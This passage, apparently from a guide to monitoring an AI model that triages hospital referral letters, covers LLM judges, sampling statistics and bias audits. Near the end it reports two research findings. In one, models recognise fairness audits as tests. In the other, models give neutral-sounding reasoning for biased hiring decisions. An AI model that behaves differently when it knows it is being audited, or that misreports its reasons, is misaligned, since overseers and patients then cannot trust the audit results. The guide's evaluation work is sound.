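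The hospital's fallback is a nurse, but a nurse can't read a full day's letters, so the hospital needs a rougher rule in case the model fails completely, such as sorting by the referring doctor's "urgent" mark. Staff should test the fallback regularly, because it may have faults too.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

A model that is reliable on the kind of letter the hospital tested may be unreliable on others. Before anyone relies on the score, software can flag letters that look different from the tested ones. It can compare simple properties, such as length, language, clinic and the share of unreadable words. It can also convert each letter into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents its content, and measure the distance to the most similar letters in the test set.

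The hospital has to choose the distance beyond which the software flags a letter. If it sets this limit so that 99% of ordinary letters pass, the software will flag about 20 ordinary letters a day along with the unusual ones. The hospital also doesn't know what letters the supplier used in training, so "unfamiliar" can only mean unlike the letters the hospital tested.

The model may read an unfamiliar letter correctly and still be misled by a familiar one. R-7706 would probably have looked ordinary, and so might a new disease described in everyday words.

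The model's own confidence is a poor substitute for this kind of check. On one of Alkaeed and colleagues' question sets, a Mistral model was right 38% of the time, but its average confidence was 91%. Confidence also changed little when rewording changed the answers.

### Language models as judges

When the output is free text, such as a summary of a letter, there may be no limit to check and no simple way to compare two answers. Many developers ask another language model, called a judge, to grade the output against written criteria. The hospital could give the judge the letter and the score of 2 and ask whether a clinician would agree with the score.

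Agreement between judges and experts can look better than it is. In Alkaeed and colleagues' check of 1,776 rewordings, two model judges accepted 1,753 and the clinician accepted 1,761. But almost all the rewordings were good, so a judge that approved everything would have agreed with the clinician more than 99% of the time. The clinician upheld 15 of the judges' 23 rejections, which is a more informative result. The panel of AI judges described earlier, which graded explanations of security flaws, did worse than a judge that approved everything. Reports of a judge's agreement with experts should give separate figures for good and bad outputs.

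Judges also share errors with the models they grade. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to mark others, it gave credit for wrong answers that matched its own. It therefore overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same company, and underrated more accurate ones. Using a different kind of judge may not help. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with a cheaper kind of grading model and found that the two tended to be wrong in the same cases and agreed with each other more than with the human labels. The language models also graded more harshly than people did.

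Judges may also score longer answers higher, or favor whichever of two answers comes first. The hospital can test for these biases by padding an answer with sentences that add no information or by swapping the order of the answers, which amounts to metamorphic testing of the judge.

Srirag and colleagues' results suggest a better way to use a judge on R-7706. Models seem to be better at finding warning signs than at weighing them, so the hospital could ask the judge to quote every warning sign in the letter and let a fixed rule decide what happens next. The rule would have to depend on which signs the judge found, not just how many, because Claude and GPT agreed on an average of 1.8 warning signs even in the least urgent simulated conversations, compared with 3.8 in the most urgent.

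### Which method to use

The choice depends on what people know about the task. It makes sense to start at the top of this table and use every row that applies, since the methods near the top rely least on another model's judgement:

| What people know | Method | Errors it misses |
|---|---|---|
| How to verify an answer cheaply | Check every output | Correct answers to the wrong question, such as an invoice for another customer |
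| Which answers are impossible or unsafe | Runtime monitor with a fallback | Plausible mistakes |
| How the answer should respond to a change | Metamorphic tests before approval and after every update | Consistent mistakes |
| Which inputs they have tested | Detection of unfamiliar inputs | Mistakes on ordinary inputs |
| That a different system can do the same task | Comparison, with people handling disagreements | Shared mistakes |
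| Only what a good answer looks like, in words | Model as judge, checked against experts | Mistakes the judge would make too |

The hospital can't easily verify a score and can set only weak limits on the score itself. Its clinicians know a lot about how a score should change when a letter changes, so metamorphic tests are the best place to start. The hospital can run them on old letters without touching the live system. It should also check every new letter against the symptom list, because this takes only four hours of nursing time a day and doesn't depend on a model. A second model would add about three hours a day, and the hospital should use one only if a set of expert-scored letters shows that it catches errors the list misses.

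## Estimating how often the component is wrong

With the symptom list in place, a nurse reads every letter that scores a 4 or 5 and every letter that mentions a listed symptom. The other 11,760 letters a week go straight to booking. Some of them are urgent, and the hospital needs to know how many. Clinicians can't read them all, but they can estimate the number by reading a sample.

### A random sample and its interval

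Suppose software picks 300 of these unread letters at random, and clinicians rate them without seeing the model's scores and find three *misses*, letters that should have scored a 4 or 5. That is a miss rate of 1%, or about 118 letters a week. Another 300 letters might have contained one miss or six, so the hospital should also report a *95% confidence interval*, a range calculated by a method that captures the true rate in 95% of samples.

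The usual textbook formula is:

rate ± 1.96 × √(rate × (1 − rate) ÷ *n*)

Here it gives −0.1% to 2.1%, and a miss rate can't be negative. The formula is generally unreliable in small samples. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) reports a test with 100 questions in which such intervals captured the true value only 92.5% of the time. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, recommends the Wilson interval for yes-or-no results:

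(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*), with *z* = 1.96

With three misses in 300 letters, the confidence interval for the miss rate runs from 0.3% to 2.9%, or about 40 to 340 missed letters a week. Halving its width would require checking roughly four times as many letters.

The calculation assumes that every unread letter had the same chance of being selected. Using only letters that someone complained about would give a much higher error rate. Later outcomes can't replace the sample either, because the hospital learns them for only some patients.

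### When the sample contains no errors

If the true miss rate is *p*, the chance that *n* random letters contain no misses is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 3 ÷ *n*, so after *n* checks without an error, the upper 95% limit on the error rate is about 3 ÷ *n*. This is called the *rule of three*, and it works for samples larger than about 30. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons reporting operations with no complications.

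Finding no misses in 300 checks supports a miss rate below about 1%. One miss among the 300 would raise that limit to about 1.6%. To support a rate below 1 in 10,000, the hospital would need about 30,000 checks without a miss, which would take about 1,000 hours of reading at two minutes a letter.

### Why testing can't establish very low failure rates

For the most dangerous systems, the required numbers are out of reach. Civil aircraft rules called for fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, showed how little a clean test contributes to such a claim. If an observer knows nothing else about a program, and it has run for *t*₀ hours without failing, the probability that it survives another *t* hours is:

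*t*₀ ÷ (*t*₀ + *t*)

A component that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of surviving another 1,000. Showing that it has an even chance of surviving a billion hours would take a billion hours of failure-free testing, or about 114,000 years.

Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, reached the same conclusion by a different calculation. They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. A tester running one copy would expect to wait over a million years for the first failure, and running 10,000 copies at once would only shorten the wait to 114 years.

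Fixing faults as they appear helps less and less. In one command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini examined, about 12 times as much testing raised the estimated time between failures less than fourfold, because the faults that cause frequent failures show up first. A fix can also introduce a new fault, so the repaired program has to be run further before anyone can be confident in it. A supplier's update to the hospital's component can do the same, so clean checks on the old version provide little evidence about the new one.

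Engineers also have other evidence, such as a good development process, backup systems or mathematical proofs. Littlewood and Strigini accept that this evidence helps but argue that it can't close a gap of several orders of magnitude. For example, if a development method has succeeded eight times out of eight, and nothing else is known about it, the chance that it succeeds next time is only (8 + 1) ÷ (8 + 2), or 90%.

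Butler and Finelli note an exception for systems that receive inputs rarely but can process them quickly. If a system receives one input a day and a test takes a tenth of a second, the million years of testing would fall to about 1.3 years. They caution that deciding whether each answer is correct often takes longer than producing it. At two seconds a letter, for example, the hospital's model could score 30,000 old letters in 17 hours, but the clinicians would still need 1,000 hours to check the results.

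Littlewood and Strigini (2011) looked back on the debate in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*. Some engineers they respected rejected failure probabilities for design faults altogether. Others cited the 1993 argument to defend certifying aircraft software without a demonstrated failure rate, which was close to the practice it had criticised. Littlewood and Strigini still preferred probabilities, because people who disagree about safety practices need some way to compare them. They also denied having set a fixed limit on what testing can show. Faster computers had made far longer tests possible, but the doubt was now whether the test oracle judged the results correctly. If the hospital's clinicians misjudge one letter in 200, for instance, their readings can't establish a miss rate of 1 in 10,000, however many letters they read.

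A long run of tests without errors can also mislead when the tests are not independent. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, found that assuming independence can make an assessment extremely optimistic, and derived more cautious limits that allow for doubt about independence. The hospital might test 3,000 letters during a quiet month and miss the kind of letter that causes errors in winter.

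### Checking more letters where errors are likely

Most randomly chosen letters are correct, so most of the reading time goes on letters that reveal no misses. The hospital can read more of the letters it suspects and then adjust for having done so. R-7706 gives it a reason to suspect letters with an old note. Suppose 760 of the unread letters each week contain one, and the clinicians check 600 letters in total:

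| Group | Letters a week | Checked | Misses found | Estimated misses a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With an old note | 760 | 100 | 10 | 76 |
| Without | 11,000 | 500 | 1 | 22 |
| Total | 11,760 | 600 | 11 | 98 |

The estimated miss rate is 98 ÷ 11,760, or 0.8%. Dividing 11 by 600 would give 1.8%, more than twice as high, because that calculation doesn't account for how the clinicians chose the letters. If the rates in the table are right, the 600 checks give an estimate about as precise as 1,140 random checks would.

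The estimate is weakest for the second group, where it is based on one miss. Its 95% interval extends to about 1.1%, or 120 letters a week, so the clinicians have to keep reading letters that look ordinary.

Software can also give each letter its own chance of selection, based on how likely an error seems. Each miss in the sample then counts as 1 divided by that letter's chance. This works only if every letter has some chance of selection and the software records that chance. The estimate becomes unstable when the software's predictions of where errors occur are badly wrong, because a miss in a letter with a 1 in 5,000 chance of selection would count as 5,000 misses.

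*Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (Marsigli and Lopez de Haro, 2026) combines sorting items into groups with giving each item its own chance of being sampled. With 500 labels on a private dataset where the error rate was 0.44%, the average squared error was 6.3 times smaller than with random sampling. On a small breast cancer dataset, using individual chances alone did slightly worse than random sampling, but the combination did 1.65 times better. In one test on images of digits, individual chances alone beat the combination.

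The best method for finding errors may not be the best for estimating how often they occur. Asgari, Olsthoorn and Panichella (2026), in *Test Case Selection for Deep Neural Networks*, compared 13 ways of selecting tests on 17 models that classify computer code. Methods based on the model's uncertainty were good at finding failures early, while those based on its internal representations estimated accuracy more reliably. Results varied so much by task and model that the hospital would have to try a method on its own letters first.

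### Combining expert and machine labels

A language model judge could read all 14,000 letters a week, including those a nurse also reads, and mark the scores that look wrong. Its raw count would be biased, like the number of flags from a scanner. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that the share of scores a judge marks wrong equals the true error rate only by luck or if the judge is perfect.

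*Prediction-powered inference* uses a small set of expert labels to measure this bias and remove it. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, give a formula for a mean that amounts to:

estimate = average machine label on the large set + average of (expert label − machine label) on the small set

Suppose clinicians check 400 random letters and find 16 wrong scores of any kind, or 4%. The judge flags 20 of the same letters, or 5%. It catches 12 of the 16 errors and wrongly flags eight correct scores. It flags 748 of the other 13,600 letters, or 5.5%. The estimate is therefore 5.5% + (4% − 5%), or 4.5%.

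The 95% interval is the estimate plus or minus:

1.96 × √(variance of (machine − expert) ÷ *n* + variance of machine labels ÷ *N*)

where *n* is the size of the small set and *N* the size of the large one. With a good judge, the labels rarely differ, so the first term is small. A later version of the method, PPI++, also gives a weak judge less weight. For simplicity, all the intervals here use the normal approximation:

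| Method | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Experts only | 4.0% | 2.1% to 5.9% |
| Judge only | 5.5% | 5.1% to 5.9% |
| Prediction-powered | 4.5% | 2.8% to 6.2% |
| PPI++ | 4.3% | 2.8% to 5.8% |

The judge's own interval is the narrowest and the least trustworthy, because it allows for chance but not for bias. The gain from the better methods is modest. Arawjo gives a formula for the number of expert labels that would be equally informative alone:

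effective labels = *n* ÷ (1 − ρ² × (1 − *n* ÷ total letters))

Here ρ² is the squared correlation between judge and experts. In this example it is 0.43, so the 400 labels give about as much information as 690 would without the judge. Arawjo's simulations suggest that a judge is worth using when ρ² is at least 0.4, and not when it is below 0.2. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) adds that if the judge is good on some kinds of item and poor on others, moving human reviews to the kinds it judges poorly can reduce the total needed by up to 12.9%.

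The method assumes that the expert-labelled letters are a random sample of the letters in question, and that nobody used them to tune the judge, even by editing its prompt. Arawjo recommends at least 30 expert labels, but 30 would be far too few for the hospital's misses. At a miss rate of 1%, 30 letters would usually contain no misses on which to base the correction.

Labels for one model's answers can't safely be used to correct a judge's verdicts on another's. Fiedler scored judges by adding the share of right answers they accept to the share of wrong answers they reject, then subtracting one, so that a judge who guesses gets 0 and a perfect judge gets 1. On biology questions, one judge scored 0.38 on answers from Qwen 2.5 but only 0.09 on answers from Gemma 3. In one comparison, using the same correction for two models gave a confident result in favour of the less accurate one. The clinicians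 therefore need to label new letters if the supplier updates the hospital's model.

### Running the model in parallel

It is easiest to collect many labels before the model goes live, while nurses still sort every letter. The hospital can run the model on the same letters and store its scores without using them to sort. Two weeks of this would give 28,000 comparisons without putting any patient at risk from the model.

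A senior clinician would settle the cases where the nurse and the model disagree and read a random sample of those where they agree, since both may make the same mistake. The comparison also shows how often the nurses miss urgent letters, which gives the hospital a standard for judging the model.

This assumes that the letters, the model and the nurses' judgement will be much the same in use as in the trial. It fails if the nurses see the scores before deciding, if the trial covers only a quiet season, or if the supplier changes the model afterwards. Doctors may also write differently once they know that software reads their letters, for example by adding alarming words to get a patient an earlier appointment. A parallel run can't reveal this because nobody acts on the scores during it.

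### Estimates without expert labels

Some methods estimate accuracy without new labels. The simplest averages the model's confidence in its answers. If the model is *calibrated*, meaning that answers given with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time, its average confidence equals its accuracy.

*Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (2026) notes that unadjusted models tend to be overconfident in practice. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) describes compensating for this with a confidence threshold. Suppose the model was wrong on 4% of the letters that experts labelled, and 4% of all the labelled letters had a confidence below 0.6. The threshold is then 0.6, and if 7% of next month's letters fall below it, the estimated error rate for that month is 7%.

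Both versions assume that the relationship between confidence and accuracy stays the same, but *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals* (2025) notes that calibration often fails when the data change. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) cites a study by Guillory and colleagues in which confidence-based accuracy estimates got worse under natural changes in the data. So the estimate is least reliable when the data change, which is when the hospital most needs it. According to *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, these methods also struggle when some classes are much rarer than others, as is common in medical imaging. Urgent letters are rare too. In addition, the hospital's supplier doesn't report confidence.

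*Drift monitoring* compares recent data with earlier data, whereas the detection of unfamiliar inputs looks at one letter at a time. It can track, for example, the daily number of high scores or the length of letters. The method assumes that errors become more common when the data change, but a new letter template could trigger an alarm without affecting any scores. The right answers can also change while the inputs stay the same, as in an example from *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (2026). If new medical guidance made a common symptom urgent, the hospital's letters and scores would look the same as before, but many of the scores would now be wrong.

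*When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) tested alarms on image classifiers. The alarms' balanced accuracy ranged from 0.72 to 0.94, where guessing gives 0.5, and the alarm based on the model's confidence did best. A separate measure taken on clean images barely correlated with how far accuracy later fell. A drift alarm is better used as a reason to check more letters, since it doesn't estimate the error rate, as Marsigli and Lopez de Haro point out.

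### Why repeated checks need a different test

Suppose the hospital tests a new sample every day, using a test with a 5% chance of a false alarm. After 30 days, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 79%. The chance also grows, though more slowly, if the hospital adds each day's letters to a running total and tests the total every day.

Repeated checks can produce false reassurance too. If the true miss rate is 1%, a weekly sample of 300 letters has about a 5% chance of containing no misses. Over a year, the chance of at least one such sample is 93%, and quoting only that week's result would misuse the rule of three.

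A *sequential test* allows for repeated checks. The hospital first chooses an acceptable miss rate, say 0.2%, and an unacceptable one, say 1%. It starts a running score at 1 and updates it after each letter:

- after a miss, multiply by 1% ÷ 0.2%, which is 5;
- after a correct letter, multiply by 99% ÷ 99.8%, which is about 0.992.

If the true rate is 0.2% or lower, the chance that the running score ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, however often anyone looks at it. If the rate is 1% and the clinicians check 300 letters a week, the score should reach 20 in less than two weeks on average. At rates in between, such as 0.4%, the score may take a long time to reach 20, or may never reach it.

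The score also falls during good weeks, so after a long good period it would respond slowly to a sudden problem. Restarting the test every month limits the delay, but it creates a 5% chance of a false alarm each month, or about one every 20 months at worst.

### How many letters to check and when to stop

The old-note letters account for most of the estimated misses, so the hospital should first send all 760 a week to a nurse, which takes about 25 hours. That leaves 11,000 unread letters a week with an estimated miss rate of 0.2%, or 22 misses. If the parallel run found that nurses miss urgent letters about as often, 0.2% would be a reasonable rate to accept, though clinicians rather than statisticians should decide that.

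A clinician could check 300 random unread letters a week, spread over all seven days, in about ten hours. Mixing in 30 letters that scored a 4 or 5 would add an hour and keep the reader from assuming that everything is routine. Those 30 letters wouldn't count towards the test. Four weeks without a miss would support a miss rate below 0.25%, which could still mean up to 28 missed letters a week.

| Result | What the hospital should do |
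|---|---|
| One miss | Rebook the patient that day, look for the same fault in other letters, and continue |
| Drift alarm | Check 600 letters that week |
| Running score reaches 20 | Stop automatic booking, send letters to the fallback and investigate |
| Supplier updates the model | Run the new version in parallel before using it, then restart the test |

A single miss shouldn't stop use of the component, because about 45% of weekly samples would contain at least one even at the acceptable miss rate. Four misses in the first 300 letters after a restart would always take the running score past 20, as would three in the first 230.

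## Detecting harm from outcomes and outside tests

A component can make few mistakes overall and still do harm. The mistakes may fall mostly on one group of people, or the component may accurately predict something other than what its users care about. The hospital's weekly sample of 300 unread letters would be slow to reveal that misses fall mostly on one group, because each sample usually contains one miss or none.

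### The risk score that predicted costs

The best-known example is *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019), which studied a commercial program that gave American patients a risk score. Health systems used the score to choose people with complex illnesses for extra help, such as more attention from nurses and additional appointments. By industry estimates, programs of this kind scored about 200 million Americans a year.

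Outsiders rarely get enough data to check such a program. At one large academic hospital, the researchers had the program's inputs, its scores, the quantity it predicted, and the patients' later costs, diagnoses and test results. The data covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients from 2013 to 2015.

The researchers compared patients with equal scores. If the score measures need for care, Black and White patients with the same score should be equally sick. But at the 97th percentile, where the program automatically referred patients for extra help, Black patients averaged 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients averaged 3.8. Black patients also had worse blood pressure, diabetes, kidney function and anaemia than White patients with the same scores.

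The gap arose because the program, which didn't use race as an input, predicted the next year's medical costs as a stand-in for health needs. Care for Black patients cost an average of $1,801 a year less than care for White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, probably because of barriers to care and lower trust in doctors, among other reasons. The program therefore underestimated Black patients' health needs even when it predicted their costs accurately. Anyone who checked the program against costs would have thought it fair, since at the median score care cost $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients.

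To estimate the effect, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated replacing healthier White patients just above the cutoff with sicker Black patients just below it, until patients on either side were equally sick. This raised the share of Black patients among those automatically selected from 17.7% to 46.5%. Doctors had some say in who joined the programme but corrected little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that picked patients at random within each score band.

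The researchers then trained new models on the same kind of data and changed only what the models predicted. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the model predicted total costs and 26.7% when it predicted active chronic conditions.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and confirmed the problem. By its measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. Predicting a mixture of health and cost reduced this excess by 84%, to 7,758. This result was experimental, and in 2019 the researchers and the manufacturer still only hoped to include such improvements in a future version.

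### Later outcome audits

An *outcome audit* compares a component's results with what later happened to people. Researchers have checked medical scores this way. SCORE2, which predicts a person's ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease, was calibrated to average risk in four European regions, and averages can hide differences within a region. According to *Navigating fairness aspects of clinical prediction models*, SCORE2 works less well in the Netherlands for people of low socioeconomic status and people of non-Dutch origin.

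Leaving race out of a model doesn't guarantee fairness. *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities* compared two versions of a model that predicts disease risk partly from family history, which is under-reported more often for some racial groups than others. The version without race underestimated the risk for Black participants. Black participants made up 66.1% of the half with the highest predicted risk under that version and 74.4% under the version with race.

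Outcome audits can also miss unequal treatment. *EQUITRIAGE* (Young and Matthews, 2026) tested five language models on emergency triage, using 9,346 pairs of cases that differed only in the patient's name and gender. DeepSeek-V3.1's scores matched actual hospital admissions about equally well for women and men. Yet it rated the female version of a case as less urgent than the male version 2.15 times as often as the reverse. Real groups of women and men differ in many ways besides gender, and those differences can hide a bias that appears when everything else stays the same.

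### Paired-input audits

A *paired-input audit* changes one attribute of an input, such as the name on a job application, and compares the results. It is a metamorphic test in which the change should not affect the result. Economists used the method on human employers long before language models existed, sending them fictitious applications under different names.

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, repeated it with 14 language models. They took about 6,000 real American job postings and made four pairs of candidates for each. The two candidates in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White name. The model had to answer "yes" or "no" to whether each candidate should get a phone interview. Each model judged 24,024 pairs, and 13 of the models also judged 48,048 pairs that differed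 by gender.

Only pairs with different answers provide evidence of a gap. GPT-3.5-turbo accepted only the White-named candidate in 953 pairs and only the Black-named candidate in 443, so the gap is:

(953 − 443) ÷ 24,024 = 2.12 percentage points

*McNemar's test* checks whether chance could explain this. Here *b* and *c* are the numbers of pairs that went each way:

(|*b* − *c*| − 1)² ÷ (*b* + *c*)

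If names made no difference, the result would exceed 3.84 about 5% of the time. For GPT-3.5-turbo, it is about 186.

| Model | Gap by race (percentage points) | Gap by gender (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 2.12 in favour of White names | 1.92 in favour of men |
| Claude 3 Haiku | None detected | 5.80 in favour of women |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 1.04 in favour of Black names | 2.12 in favour of women |
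| GPT-5.4-mini | None detected | None detected |

An earlier field experiment with human recruiters at 108 large American companies found a gap of 1.6 points in favour of White names. In the audit, every model from 2024 or later had either no clear racial gap or one in favour of Black names, the largest being 3.01 points for Llama 3.1 8B. Gao and colleagues describe this as a reversal between generations, but GPT-3.5-turbo was the only older model they tested.

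*Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (Aljohani, Ho and colleagues, 2026) tested a task closer to the hospital's. Ten models rated how urgently children needed care, with and without one added fact, such as the family needing an interpreter or having no insurance. The researchers instructed the models to ignore such facts. Adding one still changed 16.0% of the ratings from a small Qwen model, and 5.3% after the model was trained on triage cases. Larger models and medical models were not consistently better.

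The direction of the changes matters as well as their number. In EQUITRIAGE, changing the patient's gender altered 43.8% of Nemotron-3-Super's ratings, but the changes went almost equally in both directions. This makes Nemotron unreliable for men and women alike, whereas DeepSeek puts women at a disadvantage.

In *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, Young and Matthews (2026) made 1,386 comparisons and found no difference by race or sex that remained significant after they accounted for chance variation in the answers and corrected for multiple comparisons. The choice of model and settings mattered far more. Depending on that choice, the same reference patient received the higher opioid dose in 6% to 93% of responses. In a smaller study of four models, they couldn't rule out gaps of about 20 percentage points in opioid decisions, so failing to detect a difference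 is weak evidence that none exists.

### What paired tests miss

A paired test would have found nothing wrong with the program that Obermeyer and colleagues studied. Race wasn't an input, so testers couldn't have varied it, and the harm came from what the program predicted.

Even when an attribute affects a model, a test may be too simple to reveal it. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found that several leading models treated job candidates almost equally in a basic test with instructions against bias. They then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, a description of its culture, and an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. With these details, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points, in favour of Black and female candidates. The models' reasoning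 text gave neutral-sounding justifications. Gao and colleagues' prompts contained only basic facts about each job, so the gaps in real use could be quite different from those they found.

A name is also only one sign of a person's background. Karvonen and Marks found that models could become biased after inferring race from a candidate's college. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) compared names, dialect, earlier conversations and explicit labels across 14.8 million prompts. GPT-5.2's legal advice appeared to favour Black users when tested with some cues and to disfavour them when tested with others. Kusner and Loftus (2020) caution in *The long road to fairer algorithms* that few aspects of discrimination are as easy to test as a name, so experiments can underestimate it.

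Models may also recognise that they are being tested. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and triage to five recent models. When asked what a request was for, the models described obvious comparisons as tests of fairness or bias 89% of the time, but only 2% of the time when the candidates also differed in quality. None of 36 planned comparisons found a demographic gap that remained after statistical correction, and the advantage of being listed first was about as large as any demographic effect.

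An audit that finds no problem needs evidence that it could have detected one. Vohra and Ravikiran tested this by planting artificial disparities in their data. They measured a planted disparity of 0.50 as 0.48, but couldn't reliably detect disparities of 0.10 or less.

### Complaints, near misses and incident reports

Outcome audits and paired tests work best when someone already suspects which group or harm to examine. Reports from patients and staff can reveal harms that nobody thought to look for, which is one reason *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) gives for collecting them. Near misses are useful too, because *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) points out that serious incidents may follow milder ones.

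The hospital already has a good source of near misses. Every day, a nurse reads about 120 letters with a low score and a listed symptom. Each time the nurse upgrades one, the hospital learns of a mistake before it does any harm. The hospital also knows how many letters the nurse read, so it can calculate the rate of these mistakes.

Complaints are harder to interpret because the hospital doesn't know how many people had the same problem and said nothing. Drug regulators have a similar difficulty with reports of side effects. They often use the *proportional reporting ratio*, which compares how large a share of the reports about one drug mention a given side effect with the share for all other drugs:

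ratio = [*a* ÷ (*a* + *b*)] ÷ [*c* ÷ (*c* + *d*)]

Suppose the hospital applies this to a year's complaints, with translated referral letters in place of the drug and delay in place of the side effect:

| | About delay | About anything else |
|---|---|---|
| Translated letters | *a* = 9 | *b* = 11 |
| Other letters | *c* = 36 | *d* = 144 |

The ratio is 45% ÷ 20%, or 2.25, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1.3 to 4.0. *Real-World Data on Severe Cutaneous Adverse Reactions to Drugs* counts a result as a signal if there are at least three cases, the ratio is at least 2, the interval's lower limit is above 1, and the chi-squared statistic is at least 4. Here that statistic is about 6.5, so the complaints meet all four conditions.

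A signal is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't measure risk. As *Signal Detection and Monitoring Based on Longitudinal Healthcare Data* explains, the reports leave out everyone who took the drug and had no problem. The ratio also depends on what else people report. If patients with translated letters had filed 25 more complaints about parking or food, delay would have accounted for 9 of their 45 complaints and the ratio would have been 1, even though their delays were the same.

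Reports about medical AI have further gaps. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* examined the US Food and Drug Administration's database of medical device problems, focusing on AI devices authorised from 2010 to 2023. Much of the information was missing, vague or misleading, and reports contained nothing on whether a device's training data represented its patients. *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence* describes how researchers who searched several regulators' databases had to sort reports by hand because the categories had no codes for AI.

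Mandatory incident reports avoid some of the under-reporting, but they cover only serious cases. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) notes that reports under the EU's AI Act will go to different authorities, which have no duty to combine or publish them. If ten hospitals each had one similar case, the pattern might go unnoticed. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (2025) instead proposes collecting people's reports about a particular system and testing whether it harms some groups more often than others.

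### The translated letters

The complaints give the hospital a reason to check outcomes. Suppose it reviews 400 patients whom it later admitted as emergencies. For 60 of them, a translation service had put the referral letter into English:

| Letters | Patients | Scored routine | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translated | 60 | 30 | 50% |
| Not translated | 340 | 68 | 20% |

The difference is 30 percentage points and the ratio is 2.5, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1.8 to 3.5. If the model had scored translated letters as routine at the same rate as the others, there would have been 12 such patients instead of 30.

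The hospital could easily have missed this if it had relied on complaints alone. If 10% of the affected patients with translated letters had complained, compared with 30% of the other affected patients, the hospital would have received three complaints from the 60 patients with translated letters (5%) and about 20 from the other 340 (6%). The patients with the worse scores would have seemed slightly better off.

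The hospital should rule out other explanations before blaming the model:

| Possible explanation | How to check |
|---|---|
| The gap arose by chance | Unlikely, since chance alone would produce one this large less than once in 100,000 times |
| These patients more often had illnesses that gave no warning | Clinicians re-read all 400 letters without seeing the scores |
| The referring doctors wrote shorter or vaguer letters | Compare letters of similar length and detail |
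| The translation left out or softened a symptom | A second translator compares it with the original |
| The patients differed in age or went to different clinics | Compare patients of similar age within each clinic |
| Doctors admitted these patients with milder symptoms | Compare how ill patients were on arrival |
| An older version of the model scored most of the translated letters | Compare the version and date in each record |

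Under several of these explanations, the model is not at fault, but the hospital still has a problem. If the translation service dropped a symptom, for example, the patient was harmed just as much, and the hospital needs to fix the translation.

It can protect patients while it investigates. If 100 of the 2,000 daily letters are translated, a nurse could read all 100 in just over three hours.

### When only some outcomes are visible

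Another explanation is harder to rule out. The review includes only patients whose cases became emergencies, and the score affects which cases do, because an urgent score gets a patient treated sooner, which may prevent the emergency.

Suppose there were 100 urgent patients with translated letters and 100 without, and the model wrongly scored 20 in each group as routine. Patients who don't speak English well may find it harder to get an appointment moved forward when their symptoms get worse:

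| | Translated | Not translated |
|---|---|---|
| Scored routine, later an emergency | 16 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| Scored urgent, later an emergency | 16 of 80 | 16 of 80 |
| Share of emergencies scored routine | 16 of 32 = 50% | 4 of 20 = 20% |

These percentages match those in the hospital's review, but here the model treated both groups identically, so the unequal harm would come entirely from what happened after the score.

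The same difficulty arises wherever a system's decision affects which outcomes people see. A bank learns whether applicants repay only if it lends to them, and an employer sees the work of only the people it hires. Obermeyer and colleagues had to check that the extra help patients received hadn't improved their health enough to distort the comparison.

Missing outcomes can leave the true miss rate almost unknown. Suppose the hospital follows up 1,000 patients with routine scores and learns what happened to 700, of whom 14 turned out to be urgent. The miss rate is 1.4% if none of the other 300 were urgent and 31.4% if all of them were. The true rate is probably much nearer the low end, but assuming the missing patients resemble the rest could be a serious mistake if some of them died at home or went to another hospital. Death registers and other hospitals' records could fill some of the gaps.

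The best solution is to collect evidence that doesn't depend on the score. Clinicians could re-read random samples of translated and untranslated letters, including letters from patients who never came back.

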